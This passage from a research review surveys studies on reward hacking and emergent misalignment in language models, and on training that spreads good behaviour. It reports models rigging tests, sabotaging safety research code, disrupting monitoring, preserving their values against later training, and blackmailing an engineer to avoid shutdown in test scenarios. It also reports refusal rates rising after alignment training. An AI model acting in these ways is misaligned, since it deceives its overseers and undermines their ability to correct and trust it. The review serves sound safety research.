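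Carlsmith writes in an earlier essay that rewarding a model for lies its supervisor can't detect may give it dangerous motives, but that nobody yet knows which flaws in a signal lead to which dangers. A model that learned to cheat on its tasks, for example, would not necessarily try to kill people as soon as it could. He still worries about strange motives, because an AI that refuses to lie might find a harmful plan that involves no lies. He thinks people should try extremely hard to avoid having to rely on AIs with such motives.

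### What evidence could settle

Developers can test part of this dispute, which motive comes first, by saving copies of a model throughout training and giving each one questions on which the honest answer and the highly rated answer differ. The experimenters need to know the answers to these questions, and the model's supervisors need to get them wrong. Ngo's argument suggests that early copies will mostly follow the instruction. If Byrnes is right about misleading people, even the earliest copies will avoid only the deceptions that people catch.

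Whether good motivations last also depends on the strength of later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on documents about well-behaved AI improved models' behaviour, and that the effect weakened but persisted after further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) points out that this work did not cover the reasoning training that leading models receive. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that a model's character can drift substantially during reinforcement learning, which favours whatever reasoning gets results.

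Developers can also vary the order of training. In *cam's shortform*, one participant suggested training on human preferences first, so that the model takes on human values before it learns to complete tasks ruthlessly. The reply was that imperfect rewards for completing tasks could then wear those values away. Training on preferences both before and after task training might help, though the person who suggested this wasn't happy with it either.

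The hardest of these quantities to measure is how often honesty and high scores conflict. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested scored a false reply above a true one on about half of the hardest misconceptions, but the rate in ordinary training is probably much lower. Where nobody knows the right answer, a supervisor can't tell whether an honest answer deserved its low mark. Conflicts should also become more common as a model overtakes its supervisor, because it will more often be right where the supervisor is wrong. In the calculation about flattery, if conflicts rose from one question in a hundred to one in ten, the model that started out flattering in 1% of conflicts would flatter in half of them after about 100,000 training questions instead of a million.

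## Experiments on whether good and bad dispositions spread beyond training

The calculation about flattery assumes that a supervisor's mistake changes only how the model answers similar questions, but real training can have wider effects. Since 2025, several groups have taught a model one narrow kind of behaviour and found that it then acted differently on unrelated tasks. If bad behaviour spreads like this, a supervisor's mistakes can also make the model behave worse on unrelated tasks. Feedback on work that people can judge might also improve a model's conduct on work that they can't, if good behaviour spreads too.

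### From cheating on code to sabotage

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning models to write insecure code also led them to deceive people, give malicious advice and say that AI should enslave humans. The researchers deliberately chose the bad examples used for training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a less artificial cause, in which a model finds a flaw in its reward and learns to exploit it.

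The researchers started with a pretrained model and trained it on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the program exit before any test can fail. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training of Claude, choosing ones where cheating would earn the reward, and the model learned to cheat.

The researchers also tested how the model behaved in situations unrelated to this reward. They asked about its goals, invited it to cooperate with malicious people, gave it chances to frame a colleague or disrupt monitoring, and had it work on a safety research project's code. The model began to misbehave in these situations at about the point in training when it learned to cheat. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding hostile aims in about half of its answers. When working on the safety research code, it tried to sabotage the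 project 12% of the time.

The faulty tests had rewarded cheating on code and nothing else. If the model had learned only what earned the reward, it would have cheated on code and behaved normally elsewhere. The ceiling argument implies a limit on how good a model can become, but not on how far it can fall below its training signal.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other measures helped: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Inoculation prompting cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time.

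Other groups have found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and programming contest problems. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some training runs, mostly when a model had a chance to disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. On average, the prompt that asked for cheating led to the most misbehaviour, which is the opposite of Anthropic's result. But one reader of the paper pointed out that most of the rates were low and the error bars fairly wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that cheated without serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

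A flawed reward can therefore damage a model's behaviour well beyond the task, but it doesn't always do so. These studies differ in their models, tasks and preparation, so they don't show why the effect Anthropic found was so strong. Capability may be part of the reason, since after training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 misbehaved more widely than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o-mini hardly did.

A control helps rule out another explanation, that extra training on code is itself harmful. Jose and Stastny trained some models on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and others on a version of the same environment with the loopholes closed. Both groups practised programming, but only the first could earn rewards by cheating, so differences in their later conduct are probably due to the cheating.

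### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Whether bad behaviour spreads beyond training depends on the apparent purpose of the training examples as well as their content. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the spread. The first is that the model, having learned in pretraining to imitate many kinds of writer, treats its training data as evidence about the author. Competent code with a hidden security hole suggests a malicious writer, so the model becomes more like one on every subject. The same code in course material does not have this effect, because a security teacher might write it for a good reason. The second is that the spread is an accident of gradient descent, which changes parts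 of the model that serve both the narrow task and unrelated behaviour.

The study found a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated subjects and present before any fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning prevented the wider misbehaviour, and adding it to an untouched model produced it. How strongly the first training step affected the model's wider behaviour also depended on the intent behind the examples, which fits the first explanation better.

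An honest mistake by a rater should do less damage on this account, because it is weak evidence about anyone's character. But when a model earns rewards by rigging a test, it wrote the rigged program itself, which suggests that it is inclined to cheat. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports signs of this inside GPT-4o after OpenAI trained it on 6,000 examples of code that rigged its tests. An internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became more active than in models trained on honest code, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

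The 2026 study of this shared pattern also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the wider misbehaviour, even though each subject then contained fewer bad examples. This may be because someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money and cars seems more likely to mean harm than to have a single blind spot. This effect would be a problem for a supervisor who rewards the same fault across many kinds of work.

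The amount of spread may be predictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers compared how often models gave unsafe answers in the area they were trained on, such as medicine, and in another area, such as home repairs. The two rates fall on a straight line after a conversion called the probit, which expresses a percentage as a distance along a bell curve:

probit(rate in new area) = a + b × probit(rate in trained area).

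The probit of 16% is about −1, that of 50% is 0 and that of 98% is about 2. Suppose a is −1 and b is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then give them to about 16% of questions about home repairs. If training raised the medical rate to 98%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 50%.

For each pair of areas, b stayed about the same across model families and sizes, as long as training adjusted the whole network. When training mainly changed the later layers, b was lower once the model had learned the behaviour well, so less of the behaviour spread. Developers could use this to contain a flaw they know about. They would have to notice an unknown flaw in the training area before they could estimate its damage elsewhere.

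### Rewarding good behaviour

Good dispositions might spread through the same mechanism. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI released in June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for fifteen good traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and willingness to accept correction. A language model wrote difficult conversations in twelve areas, such as health, law and engineering.

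Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user is writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. A good answer withdraws the claim, invents no new sources and separates the evidence on Crohn's disease from that on ulcerative colitis. The paper does not specify who or what applied these criteria during training.

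The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computation. One received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of that training with the new conversations and rewards. They compared the models on 53 separately designed evaluations of deception, reward hacking, medical advice and other behaviour. The model with the new rewards did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

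Two further experiments checked how far the effect could reach:

- With only health conversations in the 5%, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.
- With health and science left out of the 5%, the model still improved on evaluations of physical and mental health, including some that used criteria written by physicians.

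Another control kept the new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The model trained this way did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the original rewards improved significantly on seven. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from the reward, and not just from extra practice with difficult conversations.

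Some of the gains came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked at 20 evaluations again, counting only cases that both models answered. The new model still did better on 19, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, the training had directly rewarded the traits measured by seven of those 20. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and the gain on deceptive reasoning and scheming was close to zero. The evidence on reward hacking is also mixed, since the two models misbehaved at almost the same rate (49.7% and 47.3%) in a separate measurement on impossible programming tasks. The good behaviour spread, but less evenly than one would expect from the count of 44 out of 53.

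*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar effect with safety rules. It started with a model that developers had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. After fine-tuning on examples about harassment and illegal activity, the model also behaved more safely in categories that the researchers had removed from the training data. The researchers used several written sets of principles, and the safer behaviour spread better with some sets than with others.

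These results are more impressive the more the new situations differed from those in training. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a proposal by a former researcher on models of vision, gives the example of a network trained on ordinary forks. It may recognise a new fork of similar design, but it could easily fail on a wooden fork with two prongs seen from below. Moving from health advice to programming is a large change of subject, but it may be a smaller change in the behaviour required, because inventing a medical source and rigging a software test are both dishonest. OpenAI's researchers accept this and treat a common tendency towards honesty as part of their hypothesis.

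### Did the model become better than its grader?

Neither of these studies of good behaviour answers this question. OpenAI compared its model with other models but never with the grader that had rewarded it. A grader given the right criteria may be able to recognise an invented source or a rigged test. If so, the model usefully extended a good signal to new areas but did not correct any mistakes in it.

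The missing comparison would resemble the weak-to-strong experiments, but with a grader whose mistakes are known in place of the weak teacher. Suppose a panel of physicians has agreed on the right answers to a set of medical questions, and the grader regularly prefers reassuring answers about dangerous drug combinations. Researchers could train one model on the grader's scores and an identical model on corrected scores, then test both models and the grader on new questions about dangerous combinations.

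If the first model did no better than the grader, its good behaviour would have spread only as far as the grader's judgement allowed.

A second comparison would test whether rewarding good behaviour in one area can limit the effect of a flawed reward in another. Researchers could reward a model for honesty in health conversations, where a reliable grader checks every answer, while also training it on programming tasks that reward cheating. A control model would get the same tasks and conversations, but the conversations would reward general helpfulness instead of honesty. If the first model cheated less than the control, its honesty training would have carried over to programming even though the reward there favoured cheating.

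OpenAI's health-only experiment resembles this, since both models shared 95% of their training and the one rewarded for good health advice scored better on reward hacking. But the paper does not show how often the standard training rewarded cheating, so we can't tell how much pressure to cheat the model resisted.

### Whether good behaviour lasts

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested their model's resistance to bad influences in two ways. First, they began conversations with a prompt telling the model to act as a careless medical adviser. On five health evaluations, the standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model rewarded for good traits fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt telling them to act as a careful adviser, so the new training had not simply made the model ignore its prompts.

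Second, they fine-tuned a model on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. The table shows how much its scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model rewarded for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

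The model still learned to give bad medical advice, but much less of the bad behaviour spread to other areas. It is unclear whether the rewards for good traits were responsible, because the comparison model in this experiment had received no reinforcement learning, and any long period of it might have given the same protection. Fine-tuning the standard model on the same bad advice would settle this, and the paper acknowledges the gap.

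Training on the bad advice also differed from training under a flawed supervisor, because every example was wrong, whereas a flawed supervisor rewards good behaviour most of the time and bad behaviour in the cases it misjudges. Good behaviour that survives brief training on openly bad advice might still erode if the model receives small rewards for flattery over a long period.

Researchers have also seen models act to preserve values from earlier training. This helps if those values are good and the later training signal is flawed, but does harm if the values are wrong and developers are trying to correct them. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that, during reinforcement learning, sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, much as Turner expected his tidying robot to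 do.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Developers may be able to make good behaviour spread further by teaching a model why the behaviour is good. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argued that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI had been exploring new training methods to help models learn its core values and promised to publish results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also said that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

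Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in invented workplace dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of these tests on average.

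Training Claude on examples of a model turning down similar temptations helped much less than training it on examples that also explained why the model turned them down.

| Training examples | Harmful choices afterwards |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 refusals of similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of these | about 1% |
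| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final revision | 19% |

Sonnet 4 wrote the reasoned refusals while following an extra instruction, for instance to be open about uncertainty and strongly opposed to deception. The researchers removed this instruction before training. The reasoning was in the answers, not in hidden thoughts before them.

In the advice conversations, the user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of refusals closely modelled on the tests. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older, broader set of alignment checks. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on refusals that resembled the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very unlike the tests it misbehaved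 more often than later models.

The researchers also trained the model on well-behaved answers that followed a prompt urging ruthlessness. This is the reverse of inoculation, and it reduced misbehaviour further because the prompt gave training more to correct.

Another method was to teach the principles through documents. Anthropic trained a base model on generated texts about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that stories help because a narrator can explain a character's decisions as well as describe them, but they aren't sure which features matter.

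These experiments do not show a model correcting its supervisor's mistakes either. Sonnet 4 learned from advice that Sonnet 4 had written, so the trained model clearly improved on its teacher's usual behaviour. But when writing the advice, the teacher first answered under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote its answer with the relevant section in view. The rewrite mattered most, since leaving it out raised the rate of harmful choices from about 1% to 19%. The natural explanation is that the constitution improved the advice, and the model then learned to behave well without seeing the text.

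To test whether it went further, Anthropic could have given the original Sonnet 4 the same instruction and sections of the constitution during the dilemmas, then compared its choices with the trained model's.

One result does suggest that the quality of the signal limited how much Sonnet 4 improved. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the refusals for training with the preference model, the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude on human feedback. These refusals worked even worse than those that produced the 15% in the table. The researchers think the preference model did not reliably identify appropriate behaviour in such situations.

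### Reasons under later training

The improvements from the documents lasted through further training. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had learned from documents about the constitution, and trained all four with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The three kept their advantage on every kind of evaluation.

This later training pushed in the same direction as the constitution, so it did not test whether good motivations can outlast a flawed reward. The original problem was probably a lack of relevant training rather than a flawed reward. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's safety training had included too few situations in which the model worked as an agent, so in those situations it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs act in dramatic stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had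 a name other than Claude. Teaching the model reasons provided a training signal where there had been little, which is easier than overcoming one that rewards the wrong behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encourage cheating. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements its research agents found in August 2026 would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Researchers could test this by training each of the four versions of Claude on programming tasks with faulty tests, then measuring how soon it learned to cheat and whether the cheating spread.
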